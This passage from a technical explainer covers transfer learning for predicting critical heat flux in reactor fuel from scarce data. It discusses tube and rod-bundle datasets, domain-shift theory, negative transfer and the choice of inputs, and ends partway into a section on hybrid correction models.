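# Transfer learning for safety-critical engineering models with scarce data, and how to validate it before use

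## What transfer learning does and why safety models need it

Transfer learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on a large dataset from one setting and adapt it to a related setting where data are scarce. Stevo Bozinovski proposed the idea for neural networks in 1976, and researchers now use it widely in image recognition and medical imaging. It is especially attractive in engineering because the quantities that limit safe operation, such as the load that cracks a structure or the heat that damages a reactor's fuel, are often the hardest and most expensive to measure. Engineers must therefore build their models from very few data points.

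Reactor fuel is an unusually well-documented case. Water-cooled fuel must stay below its critical heat flux (CHF). Heat flux is the rate of heat flow through each square metre of surface, and at the critical value boiling stops cooling the surface effectively and its temperature can jump. Experimenters have measured CHF for some 60 years, often using just a heated tube with water flowing up through it. *Critical Heat Flux Data Used to Generate the 2006 Groeneveld Lookup Tables* (Groeneveld, 2019) compiled over 25,000 such measurements for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and nearly 25,000 are now public.

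Reactor cores differ in shape from tubes. Power reactors hold bundles of thin rods with water running between them, and research reactors often use flat fuel plates separated by narrow rectangular channels. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2025) had 400 test runs on such channels for *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains*. Public rod-bundle data are more plentiful, but in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) judge them too few to train a high-performance model for bundles alone. Transfer learning might make up part of the shortfall by drawing on the tube data. Whether it does, and how an engineer could tell before relying on the result, depends on how a safety analysis uses critical heat flux (CHF) and on how tubes and bundles differ.

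### Critical heat flux and the margin to it

Boiling removes heat very well as long as liquid keeps reaching the hot surface. In a pressurised-water reactor, where the coolant is mostly liquid, bubbles form on the fuel rod, grow and detach, and cooler liquid takes their place. If the heat flux rises far enough, vapour cuts the liquid off from the surface, which engineers call departure from nucleate boiling. Its cause remains uncertain, though Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues report in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* that bubble crowding is the likely explanation. In a boiling-water reactor, the usual failure is dryout, in which a thin film of water climbing the rod, surrounded by steam, evaporates. The temperature typically rises more gently after dryout than after departure from nucleate boiling.

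Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat whatever happens to the coolant. When cooling deteriorates, the metal cladding around the fuel gets hotter until the weaker mechanism can carry the heat away, and the cladding may soften or melt first. Fossil-fuelled boiler tubes do not pose the same danger, because temperature is the controlled quantity there. That is why, according to the NRC report, few people urgently needed CHF measurements before reactors existed.

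For pressurised-water reactors, analysts express the margin as the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

DNBR = predicted critical heat flux ÷ actual local heat flux

If a model predicts a CHF of 2,400 kW/m² at a spot where the fuel delivers 1,600 kW/m², the DNBR there is 1.5. The model predicts a boiling crisis when the DNBR falls to 1.

A safety analysis simulates the reactor in normal operation and in the disturbances expected over its life, and checks that the DNBR stays high enough everywhere. Kaizer and colleagues, who review such models at the NRC, work through a small test bundle of 25 rods in a five-by-five array, with 36 channels for the water. A computer code that divides each channel into 48 levels has 1,728 nodes. It calculates the local flow conditions at every node, and the CHF model uses them as inputs. The analyst then looks for the lowest DNBR. If the model predicts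 too high a CHF at the node where the true DNBR is lowest, the calculated minimum can move to another node, and the analyst will miss the weakest spot.

The direction of an error therefore matters as much as its size. A conservative model predicts the crisis before it would occur, and a non-conservative one predicts it too late. If the true CHF in the example above were 1,800 kW/m², the real ratio would be about 1.13, but the analyst would see 1.5.

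### Why the data run short

CHF tests are expensive, and some conditions are hard to reach. To study fast flow that already contains a lot of steam, a laboratory needs either a preheater or mixer to feed both water and steam into the test section, or a very long test section. When the water is far below its boiling point, the boiling crisis can come so quickly that every measurement in some tests burned out the test section, according to the NRC report. Low pressure makes the flow unstable, which can lower the CHF.

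Ownership is a second obstacle, because fuel vendors test their own bundles and generally keep the results private. The grids that hold fuel rods apart often carry small vanes that stir the water and raise the CHF, but the size of the increase is usually a trade secret. Even Groeneveld's compilation of tube data lists several datasets by name, with the numbers withheld.

No one can push a working reactor into a boiling crisis to collect data. Kaizer and colleagues observe that there will be no measurements of critical heat flux (CHF) from the reactor under the conditions the analysis covers. The evidence has to come from test rigs, most of them electrically heated, and from an argument that the rig resembles the reactor closely enough.

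A large database can contain few measurements of any one design. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, used a rod-bundle database that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored and published in 1982. It holds 11,077 measurements from 235 test sections, an average of about 47 per section, and the sections differ in the number of rods, the spacing, the grids and the pattern of heating. A vendor with a new grid design starts with no measurements of it.

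### The tube database

The public tube file contains 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, all from uniformly heated vertical tubes with water flowing upward. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, describe it as the largest known public CHF dataset. It omits the proprietary sets, so it is slightly smaller than the compilation it came from. Each row gives the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the inlet temperature, the mass flux, the quality and the measured CHF. Mass flux is the mass of water passing through each square metre of the channel's cross-section per second. Quality is roughly the fraction of the flow that is steam, calculated from an energy balance; a negative value means the liquid is below its boiling point.

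| | Tubes (NRC file) | Rectangular channels | Rod bundles (EPRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 24,579 | 400 | 11,077 |
| Diameter | 2–16 mm, tube bore | 2.4–4.7 mm, hydraulic diameter | 9.5–19.8 mm, rod diameter |
| Heated length | 0.05–20 m | 0.15–0.69 m | 0.8–4.3 m |
| Pressure | 0.1–20 MPa | 4.1–13.8 MPa | 1–17 MPa |
| Mass flux (kg/m²s) | 8–7,964 | 23–6,487 | 50–6,000 |
| Outlet quality | −0.50 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 0.99 | not listed |
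| Heat flux (kW/m²) | 50–16,339 | 151–7,772 | 200–4,000, bundle average |

The tube data cover the full ranges of pressure, mass flux and length in the other two columns. This is encouraging, but the ranges don't show how evenly the data are spread. Three of the 59 sources supply 43% of the tube measurements, so some combinations of conditions have many measurements and others almost none. Groeneveld's NRC report lists the regions with little data: fast flow with high quality, slow flow with low quality, and pressures between 0.2 and 0.5 MPa. The three entries in the diameter row can't be compared directly because they are not the same quantity.

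The measurements also carry error. In 1970 a group of European laboratories tested nominally identical tubes under identical conditions. Their results agreed to within about 10%, apart from two outliers that the organisers later disqualified. A model reported to predict CHF much more closely than that, across many laboratories' data, deserves some suspicion.

### Lookup tables and correlations

Engineers predicted CHF long before machine learning, and their older tools remain the standard for comparison. One such tool is the empirical correlation, a formula with constants fitted to measurements. Most correlations for tubes calculate CHF from pressure, mass flux, quality and diameter. *Critical heat flux in subcooled flow boiling* presents one with five adjustable constants that uses diameter, heated length, mass flux, pressure and inlet quality, and has a mean absolute error of 10.3%. It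 applies only to subcooled conditions, where the water as a whole is still below its boiling point. Such limits are typical because the relationship changes with the flow pattern, and a formula that fits one pattern fails in another. Researchers have therefore published more than 500 correlations for water in tubes.

A lookup table replaces the formula with a grid of values. *The 2006 CHF look-up table* gives the CHF in an 8 mm tube at 24 pressures, 20 mass fluxes and 23 qualities, for a total of 11,040 entries, and the user interpolates linearly between them. For a tube of diameter D mm, the user multiplies the result by (D/8)^−0.5, so a 16 mm tube gets about 71% of the tabulated value.

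The table's makers began with a "skeleton" of values from an earlier table and from established formulas. Where there were measurements near an entry's conditions, they adjusted each measurement to those exact conditions and replaced the skeleton value with the weighted average. They kept the skeleton values elsewhere, then smoothed the whole grid. Some entries therefore summarise many experiments, while others are educated guesses, including a few for conditions that no experiment could produce, included only to make interpolation work.

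Groeneveld regards the table as more accurate than other available methods and applicable over a wider range. In the benchmark specification, Le Corre and colleagues put its root-mean-square error at nearly 39% when the local conditions are held fixed, and call that accuracy essentially insufficient for many applications. Both judgements can be right, because a method can be more accurate than the alternatives over the whole range of conditions and still be too inaccurate for setting the power limit of a particular fuel design.

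### How source and target can differ

Furlong and colleagues define the formal terms of transfer learning in their paper on rectangular channels. A *domain* consists of a space of possible inputs X and a probability distribution P(X), which describes how often each input occurs. A *task* consists of the possible outputs Y and the distribution P(Y|X), which describes how likely each output is for a given input. Here X might be diameter, pressure, mass flux and quality, and Y is the CHF. The source domain is the data-rich setting, in this case tubes, and the target domain is the data-poor setting where someone needs predictions, such as rod bundles.

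Covariate shift means that the inputs occur with different frequencies in the source and the target, so P_source(X) ≠ P_target(X). If most tube tests ran at high pressure and the bundle analysis concerns low pressure, the training data contain few low-pressure examples, even though boiling may follow the same rule in tubes and bundles.

Conditional shift means that the rule itself differs: P_source(Y|X) ≠ P_target(Y|X). The same pressure, mass flux, quality and diameter produce one CHF in a tube and another in a bundle. Water in a bundle mixes and flows sideways between channels, neighbouring rods may run at different powers, and spacer grids disturb the stream. The NRC report gives a formula for the last effect:

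CHF = CHF₀ × (1 + a·e^(−b·L/D))

CHF₀ is the CHF without a grid, L is the distance downstream of the grid, D is the diameter, a depends on how much of the channel the grid blocks, and b sets how fast the effect fades. Two points with identical local conditions, one just past a grid and one far from it, have different CHF values. A model whose inputs omit the grid will predict the same CHF for both, however much tube data it was trained on.

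Surface shape has the opposite effect to grids. Water flows along the inside of a tube but along the outside of the rods in a bundle. In experiments on annuli, where water flows between a rod and a surrounding tube, CHF was lower on the inner rod than in a tube, especially at higher qualities. A tube model will therefore tend to err on the safe side if it leaves out grids, and on the unsafe side if it leaves out surface shape. Because conditional shift can go in either direction, an engineer can't correct for it by always adjusting predictions the same way.

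An engineer can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, by comparing the conditions in the source data with those the reactor will operate under. Conditional shift is harder to detect because that requires measured outputs from the target domain, which are scarce.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and negative transfer

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into a prediction. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the source data. In *fine-tuning*, it further adjusts some or all of those weights using the target data. An *unadapted model* is a pretrained network applied to the target without fine-tuning.

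A *from-scratch model* starts from random weights and is trained only on target data. The starting weights hardly matter when data is plentiful, but they matter a great deal when there are only a few hundred measurements. Pretraining can help by supplying better starting weights, but it can also supply worse ones. If the pretrained weights encode a relationship that holds in tubes but fails in bundles, fine-tuning may settle on a poor solution close to those weights. *Negative transfer* occurs when a model that used source data predicts the target worse than the from-scratch model does.

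A test of whether transfer learning helps has to compare the fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch. Suppose a bundle lookup table has an average error of 25%, a fine-tuned network 15% and a from-scratch network 12%. The fine-tuned network is much more accurate than the table, but pre-training on tube data has raised its error by 3 percentage points.

### Why a good average is not enough

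*Verification* checks that the software correctly computes what its designers intended, for instance by comparing its output with a known exact solution. *Validation* compares predictions with measurements to test whether the model matches reality for a particular use. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far a prediction may lie from the truth. A network can pass verification, with every weight copied correctly into the reactor code, and still make wrong predictions for bundles.

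Under NRC guidance, the combined uncertainty of a code and its application in a licensing calculation must be smaller than the design margin for the safety quantity in question, such as DNBR. CASL, a US consortium that developed simulation software for light-water reactors, distinguished a code's capability (evidence that it has the functions a problem requires) from its credibility (evidence that gives confidence in its results). Kaizer and colleagues go further and treat credibility as a yes-or-no decision about whether a model can be trusted for its intended purpose, so the same CHF model might be acceptable for a homework problem but not for a safety limit.

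An average error helps little with that decision because it doesn't show how often large errors occur. When Furlong and colleagues tested the 2006 lookup table on 1,216 tube measurements for their rod-bundle assessment, the median error was about 12%, but 22% of the predictions were off by more than 25%. Averages of absolute error also treat safe and unsafe misses alike, whereas the usual US criterion for pressurised-water reactors requires a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids a boiling crisis.

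A score can also be good for the wrong reason, and the tube database contains a neat trap of this kind. In a uniformly heated tube, the heat that enters through the wall must equal the heat the water gains:

heat flux = G × D × (enthalpy gain) ÷ (4 × L)

Here G is the mass flux, D the diameter and L the heated length, and the enthalpy gain follows from the inlet condition, the outlet quality and the pressure. The first row of the public file describes a 4 mm tube, 0.396 m long, at a mass flux of 77.5 kg/m²s and an outlet quality of 0.84. The formula gives a CHF of about 433 kW/m², and the file records 442 kW/m². The formula does not model the boiling crisis, but it works because the compilers calculated the outlet quality from the measured CHF. A network that received all these inputs could score almost perfectly by learning the heat balance, yet be useless for predicting when a surface stops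 being cooled. Le Corre and colleagues therefore told participants in their benchmark to leave out at least one of the quantities in the heat balance.

Heated length is a subtler example of the problem. It correlates clearly with CHF in the tube data, and nearly all the models entered in the benchmark used it. But Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, warn that the link is not causal, because there is no good physical reason for the CHF at the outlet of a long tube to depend on the length itself. Including heated length improves a model's score on tubes, but testing on tubes cannot establish whether the relationship still holds in a bundle, where heating is uneven and water moves between channels.

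## When pretraining on related data helps and when it harms

Theorists have made it easier to predict whether source data will help by splitting the target error into parts, some of which an engineer can estimate before running any target experiments. In some simple cases, they can also calculate the number of target measurements beyond which source data do more harm than good.

### An upper limit on the target error

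The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classification, where a model gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a rod under given conditions will reach the boiling crisis. For any model h from a chosen family of models:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × distance + λ

The source error is the fraction of wrong answers that h gives in the source domain, which a large source dataset measures well.

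The distance compares source inputs with target inputs. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs, and half the distance is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair of models. An engineer can estimate the distance without any outputs by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and converting its error rate into an approximate distance. The result is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates the two sets perfectly. At 2, half the distance is 1, which makes the limit useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

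The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. It is small when one model works well in both domains. With a source error of 0.05, a half-distance of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19.

The limit follows from comparing h with the best joint model, h*. On a target case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ × distance higher on target inputs than on source inputs. On source inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ × distance gives the limit.

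### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the joint error

λ includes the error of h* on the target, so estimating it takes target outputs. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of these to estimate it accurately would have no need to adapt a source model. Their own experiments used product reviews from Amazon, and they treated λ as negligible, since words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

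We have no such assurance for boiling. Two bundles that run at the same conditions, one with mixing vanes and one without, have the same source error and distance, but λ may be small for one and large for the other. Conditional shift and a family of models too simple to fit both domains at once both affect the limit through λ.

A better algorithm would not remove the difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without target outputs, transfer is not guaranteed to succeed even if the same input-output rule holds in both domains. A guarantee also requires that the inputs be similar and that the model family contain a model that does well in both domains. The paper also examines a common remedy for covariate shift, giving extra weight to source cases that resemble the target inputs. For some pairs of tasks that look exactly alike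 in the available data, this reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

The limit is also very loose. Its full version adds an allowance for estimating the distance from a finite sample:

4 × √[(2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here d measures the flexibility of the model family, m is the number of inputs from each domain, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For d = 10, m = 400 and δ = 0.05, the allowance alone is 2.3. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 445,000 inputs from each domain, about 18 times the size of the tube file. The result can therefore guide what an engineer checks, but the number itself is unsuitable for a safety analysis.

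### The counterpart for regression

Critical heat flux (CHF) is a quantity, so predicting it is a regression problem, and what matters is the size of an error. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the frequency of disagreement with its average size. Their *discrepancy* is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between the pair's average disagreement on source inputs and on target inputs. Write h_S for the family's best source model and h_T for its best target model. Then:

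target error of h ≤ target error of h_T + gap between h and h_S + discrepancy + gap between h_S and h_T

Suppose the best possible bundle model has an average error of 100 kW/m² and the discrepancy is 80. Averaged over tube inputs, the trained tube network differs from the best tube model by at most 50, and the best tube and bundle models differ by 300. The trained network's error on bundles is then at most 530 kW/m². The 50 and the 80 can be estimated from tube data and a list of bundle conditions, but estimating the other 400 requires measured CHF in bundles.

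This result requires a measure of error that obeys the triangle inequality. Absolute error does, but squared error doesn't, because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. For squared error, Mansour and colleagues proved a separate limit on how much the error at any single point can change when one trains on source data instead of target data. It applies to kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions and penalises complicated ones. Even when the discrepancy is zero, this limit is proportional to the root-mean-square gap between the source rule and the target rule.

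They also showed that reweighting has a limit. In classification, if 20% of the target inputs fall in a region with no source data, and models in the family can disagree about that region, no weighting of the source cases can reduce the discrepancy below 0.2.

### A linear example

For a linear model, we can calculate exact errors instead of these limits. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise of variance s². The inputs are independent and normally distributed, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The source and target have different weights, and g is the sum of the squared differences between them. Assume there is enough source data to know the source weights exactly. The excess error is the mean squared error minus s², the error from noise that no model can remove.

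The unadapted source model has an excess error of g, however many target points there are. A from-scratch model, fitted by least squares to n target points, has an average excess error of

V = s²d / (n − d − 1)

An engineer can also blend the two, giving weight a to the target fit and 1 − a to the source weights. The error of the blend is

(1 − a)²g + a²V

which is lowest at a = g/(g + V). The table uses d = 10, s² = 1 and g = 0.2.

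| Target points | From scratch | Unadapted | Blend with a = 0.2 | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.143 (a = 0.29) |
| 61 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.100 (a = 0.50) |
| 86 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.080 (a = 0.60) |
| 111 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.132 | 0.067 (a = 0.67) |

With 31 target points, the source model is far better than one trained from scratch, and blending the two does better than either. The source and scratch models perform equally well at 61 points. A blend fixed at a = 0.2 does well until about 86 points. At 111, its error is 0.132, against 0.100 for the scratch model. This is negative transfer, and it happens because the target data now deserve more weight than the fixed blend gives them.

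Fine-tuning produces blends of this kind. In *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (2021), Obst, Ghattas and colleagues proved that when gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, starts from the source weights of a linear model, every intermediate result is a mix of the source fit and the target fit. After k steps of size η, the source fit's share in a given direction of the input space is (1 − ηv)^k, where v measures how widely the target inputs vary in that direction. After twenty steps, that share is 12% if ηv is 0.1 and 82% if ηv is 0.01. A fine-tuned model can therefore be well adapted to pressure, which the bundle tests varied widely, and still follow the tube rule for an input that they barely varied.

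### Choosing the blend from scarce data

The best blend depends on g, which can only be estimated from the same small target dataset. An obvious estimate is the squared distance between the source weights and the from-scratch weights. This averages g + V, because noise in the target fit adds to the apparent gap. At 31 points the average is 0.7, although g is only 0.2. Subtracting V corrects the average, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of at least 0.3, which is larger than g. At 111 points the standard deviation falls to about 0.1, but with that much data the from-scratch model is fairly good anyway.

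Linear models have some protection against getting this wrong. In *Data enriched linear regression*, Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) fitted models to a small dataset and a large, possibly biased one while penalising differences between their predictions. They proved that with normally distributed noise, at least 5 coefficients and at least 10 error degrees of freedom (data points minus coefficients), using the small dataset alone is *inadmissible*, however biased the large one is. This means that some other method's average error is never larger, whatever the true coefficients, and is sometimes smaller. The example above meets the theorem's conditions with 20 or more target points. The theorem doesn't cover a neural network fine-tuned for an arbitrary number of steps.

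Ben-David and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They derived an upper limit on the target error of classifiers trained to minimize a weighted combination of source and target errors. Above a cut-off of about d/A² target points, where A combines the half-distance, its sampling allowance and λ, this limit is lowest when training uses no source data, however much is available. For values close to those of their review data, d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the cut-off is about 3,130 target points.

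The results disagree because the two calculations penalise bias differently. The penalty grows in proportion to the weight on the source in the classification limit, but with the square of that weight in the linear example, where a very small source contribution therefore adds almost no penalty and still reduces noise. A worst-case limit is also more pessimistic than an average. For engineering purposes, both results imply that the source should count for less as target measurements accumulate.

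### How an average gain can hide a local loss

All the errors in the table are averages over the target inputs. Obst and colleagues derived the gain that fine-tuning gives at each input and found that it can be positive for some inputs and negative for others. They add that a gain at every input may be impossible.

Suppose the linear example has 31 target points, and the source and target differ only in the weight of one input, say quality. At a condition where quality is 3 standard deviations from its mean and the squares of the other nine inputs add up to a typical 9, the excess error is 0.90 for the from-scratch model, 1.80 for the unadapted model and 0.99 for the best blend. The blend is therefore 10% worse than the from-scratch model at this condition, even though it cuts the average error by more than 70%, from 0.500 to 0.143.

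A reactor analysis depends on the node with the lowest departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), which may well be unusual in the data. An engineer who compares only average errors could adopt the transferred model and lose accuracy at that node.

### Models with more weights than data

The linear example assumes more target points than weights, but neural networks usually have far more weights than a few hundred measurements can determine, and the theory is different in that case.

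Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, analysed linear models with more parameters than data, in which fine-tuning carries a penalty for moving away from the source weights. With evenly spread inputs and a vanishingly small penalty, transfer beats training from scratch exactly when

2 w_S·w_T > |w_S|² + σ_S² × p / (p − n_S − 1)

Here w_S and w_T are the true source and target weights, p is the number of parameters, n_S is the number of source points and σ_S² is the variance of the source noise. The number of target points doesn't appear, so if transfer helps with 10 of them, it also helps with 10,000, provided the parameters still outnumber the data.

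This is because a small dataset determines the weights in only some directions, and both models learn the same values there. In the remaining directions, each model keeps its starting weights. Transfer helps if the source weights are a better starting point than zero. More target data can't change whether transfer helps, but it shrinks the benefit because fewer directions remain undetermined. With 1,000 parameters, 100 target points leave 90% of the initial advantage and 900 leave 10%.

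It is hard to say which picture fits a CHF network. Its parameters outnumber the bundle measurements, as in Hedges's analysis, but reactor conditions are far from evenly spread, and engineers tune the transferred and from-scratch models separately instead of giving them the same penalty. It is therefore sensible to compare the two models at several target dataset sizes, without assuming that a break-even point does or doesn't exist.

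Hedges also found that the source model that scores best on its own task is generally not the best starting point for the target task. When the target shares only part of the source signal, the source model should be trained with a stronger penalty on large weights than is best for its own task. Experiments with neural networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and newsgroup posts showed the same pattern. Those were classification tasks, so the result is only suggestive for CHF, but it is a reason to try several tube networks, not just the one with the lowest tube error.

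Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, studied networks that learn features, meaning useful combinations of the inputs, during pretraining. In one version the network is linear, the source data are unlimited, and fine-tuning adjusts only the final layer. Transfer then always helps if the two tasks have anything in common. Putting numbers into their formula (an alignment of 0.9 between the tasks and a feature strength of 5) gives the following losses, where the number of target points is a fraction of the number of inputs:

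| Target points per input | From random start | After pretraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The gain from pretraining rises and then falls as the amount of target data grows. With almost no target data, pretraining helps little, because the final layer still has to learn from that data how to use the pretrained feature. In the synthetic test by Furlong and colleagues, the advantage of fine-tuning over training from scratch rose and then fell between 75 and 500 target points, but it never reached one percentage point, and the pattern may be due to chance.

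Pretraining on a small source dataset can hurt performance on the target task, which is called negative transfer. Lauditi and colleagues found, both in theory and on real image datasets, that strong feature learning can cause this by fitting accidental patterns in the source data and carrying them over to the target task.

### What favours transfer from tubes to bundles

These results let engineers judge a proposed source before training on it, starting with the physics. Tubes and bundles both fail when liquid stops reaching a hot surface, which is a reason to expect the best tube and bundle models to be similar. That reason is weaker where the mechanism changes, for instance between departure from nucleate boiling and dryout. Where the source and target are too different for direct transfer, transfer through an intermediate case may work. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*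 (Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models of intermediate structures.

The inputs must overlap as well, because reweighting cannot make up for a lack of tube tests in a region of bundle conditions. How well the tube dataset covers bundle conditions has to be measured. Even with perfect coverage, conditional shift limits how much the tube data can help. Spacer grids and surface shape both contribute to g but push CHF in opposite directions, so a small average difference between tubes and bundles might conceal two large effects.

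The number of target points matters only in relation to the complexity of the model. In the linear example the break-even point is

n = d + 1 + s²d/g

With g = 0.2, a model with 10 inputs breaks even at 61 data points and one with 100 inputs at 601. If g falls to 0.05, the 10-input model breaks even at 211. A few hundred measurements can therefore be plenty for a correlation with five constants but far too few for a flexible network.

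Source noise matters less for the tube data than it would for a small source set. Suppose the source weights come from a least-squares fit to N points with the same noise as the target. The unadapted model's error is then g + s²d/(N − d − 1). With N = 100 this is 0.31 instead of 0.20, but with the 24,579 tube measurements the increase is only 0.0004. This calculation assumes independent errors, which may not hold for the tube file because a few sources supply much of it. If a laboratory's instruments always read 10% high, for example, averaging more of its measurements won't remove the bias.

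### Scores that predict whether transfer will help

Researchers have tried to replace these judgements with a score that an engineer could compute before choosing a source. The simplest score uses the approximate distance between the source and target inputs. On the product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that this distance correlated well with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another. That result depended on λ being negligible. For bundles, such a score would not capture the effect of mixing vanes at all.

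A score that responds to conditional shift has to use target outputs. Obst and colleagues tried inserting estimated weights and noise levels into their formula for the gain at each input, but found that this worked poorly in most situations. They instead proposed a statistical test that keeps the from-scratch model for a given input unless there is good evidence that the fine-tuned model is better. They reported good results on synthetic data and electricity consumption data. The user must still judge an upper limit on the distance between source and target weights relative to the noise, even though this distance is uncertain.

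Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, had more success with estimated gains, which they averaged over a set of target inputs. Their method adds source data in small batches. It estimates how much each batch would reduce the target error, subtracts a small allowance for uncertainty, and stops when the result is no longer positive. They tested it on synthetic linear problems with 50 inputs, 100 to 10,000 target points and up to 10,000 source points, repeating each experiment 250 times.

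The method greatly reduced error on small target datasets when the source and target were close. If they were far apart, it used nothing from the source and matched the model trained from scratch. In a separate experiment with 10,000 target points, it stopped using the source once the distance between the source and target weights exceeded about 0.5. The gains also shrank as source noise increased, and disappeared when it roughly equaled the target noise.

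Results on real data were weaker. Cherkaoui and colleagues split two regression datasets, including the Boston housing data, into related source and target groups. Most of the methods they compared performed similarly. On the Boston data, these methods generally avoided the harm from pooling all the data, but performed about the same as the model trained from scratch. The team attributes this to relationships that were not really linear, and sees the main benefit as preventing large losses.

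In the linear example with 31 target points, where V is 0.5, such a score can be used to choose between the unadapted and from-scratch models by taking the corrected estimate of g. A rough calculation, assuming that the noise variance is known and that the ten weights have equal, independent errors, shows how often this choice is wrong. If the true g is 0.2, it wrongly rejects the source model about 15% of the time. If the true g is 1.0, so that the source model has twice the error of the from-scratch one, it wrongly accepts the source model about 15% of the time. Closer to break-even, the choice approaches a coin toss, but a mistake also adds less error.

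A score like this can screen out a clearly unsuitable source, but it can't replace a direct comparison on target measurements that neither model has used. It also uses some of the scarce target data. Cherkaoui and colleagues typically set aside about 50 target points to calibrate their rule, which is an eighth of the 400 rectangular-channel tests and slightly more than the average for a test section in the Electric Power Research Institute's rod-bundle database.

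## Measuring the gap between source and target before adapting

Before fine-tuning, an engineer can learn a good deal about how well a tube model will carry over to bundles. The engineer first chooses inputs that mean the same thing in both domains, then compares the conditions that the two datasets cover, and finally runs the unadapted model on whatever target measurements exist to get a baseline. If the tube model already predicts bundles well, elaborate adaptation may not be worthwhile, and if it doesn't, the pattern of errors gives some idea of what is missing. Furlong and colleagues tested unadapted networks on a rod bundle in February 2026 for this reason, before attempting transfer learning.

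### Choosing inputs that carry over

Models of critical heat flux (CHF) describe the flow in three main ways. An *inlet-based* model uses diameter, heated length, pressure, mass flux and inlet subcooling (how far the entering water is below its boiling point). A *local* model uses only diameter, pressure, mass flux and the quality at the point of interest. A *semilocal* model adds heated length to the local inputs and was the usual choice in the international benchmark.

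Upstream information improves accuracy on tubes. An inlet-based network reached a mean error of 2.9% on 2,458 unseen tube measurements. Furlong and colleagues report tube errors of 8.8% for a semilocal network and 13.8% for a local one in their larger bundle assessment of September 2026. They nevertheless left inlet-based models out of the bundle tests, because the heat balance that links inlet to outlet in a tube does not hold when water crosses between channels.

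Heated length is more weakly linked to the inlet, and this link may not transfer. In *The Effect of Reduction of Input-parameters on Data-driven Prediction*, Khalid et al. trained models on rod-bundle data and found that length was the most influential input there too, but this might not hold for a new design.

Diameter looks harmless by comparison, but its meaning changes with the geometry. For channels that aren't round, engineers can use the heated equivalent diameter:

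heated equivalent diameter = 4 × flow area ÷ heated perimeter

The heated diameter is four times the flow area divided by the heated perimeter, which in a heated tube equals the bore. The more familiar hydraulic diameter divides by the whole wetted perimeter, including unheated walls. *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the heated diameter for annuli because only the heated surface supplies power to the water. For a 10 mm heated rod inside a 20 mm unheated tube, the hydraulic diameter is 10 mm and the heated diameter is 30 mm.

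A test bundle might have rods 9.5 mm across, with their centres 12.6 mm apart and a 3 mm gap between the outer rods and an unheated wall. The heated equivalent diameter is then 11.8 mm for a channel between four rods, 16.7 mm for one along the wall and 22.7 mm for one in a corner. The widest tube in the public file is 16 mm. A network trained on tubes would calculate the corner channel's CHF as if it were a 22.7 mm tube, although the corner is a small space bounded by a quarter of one heated rod and unheated walls.

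Another way to make inputs comparable is to use dimensionless groups, such as the ratio of length to diameter or the Weber number, which compares the flow's inertia with surface tension. Khalid et al. (2024), in *Dependence Of Critical Heat Flux In Vertical Flow Systems*, combined such groups with ordinary inputs and reported a mean absolute error of 8.85% for a neural network. The groups do not solve the diameter problem, because when the meaning of diameter changes, so does the meaning of any group that contains it.

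One of their most influential inputs also needs care. The boiling number is usually defined as

boiling number = heat flux ÷ (mass flux × latent heat)

If the heat flux in this formula is the measured CHF, a network can recover the CHF by multiplying the boiling number by the mass flux and the latent heat, which is determined by the pressure. Anyone who uses the boiling number as an input should check that it is available before the CHF is known.

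### Correcting an established formula

A hybrid model starts from an existing formula or table and adds a learned correction:

predicted CHF = base prediction + predicted residual

To train the hybrid model, the engineer runs the base formula on every measurement and subtracts the result from the measured CHF to get the residual. If the formula gives 2,000 kW/m² and the experiment gave 2,300, the residual is 300. A network then learns to predict the residual from the inputs. For a new condition where the formula gives 1,800 and the network predicts a residual of 250, the hybrid's prediction is the sum, 2,050.

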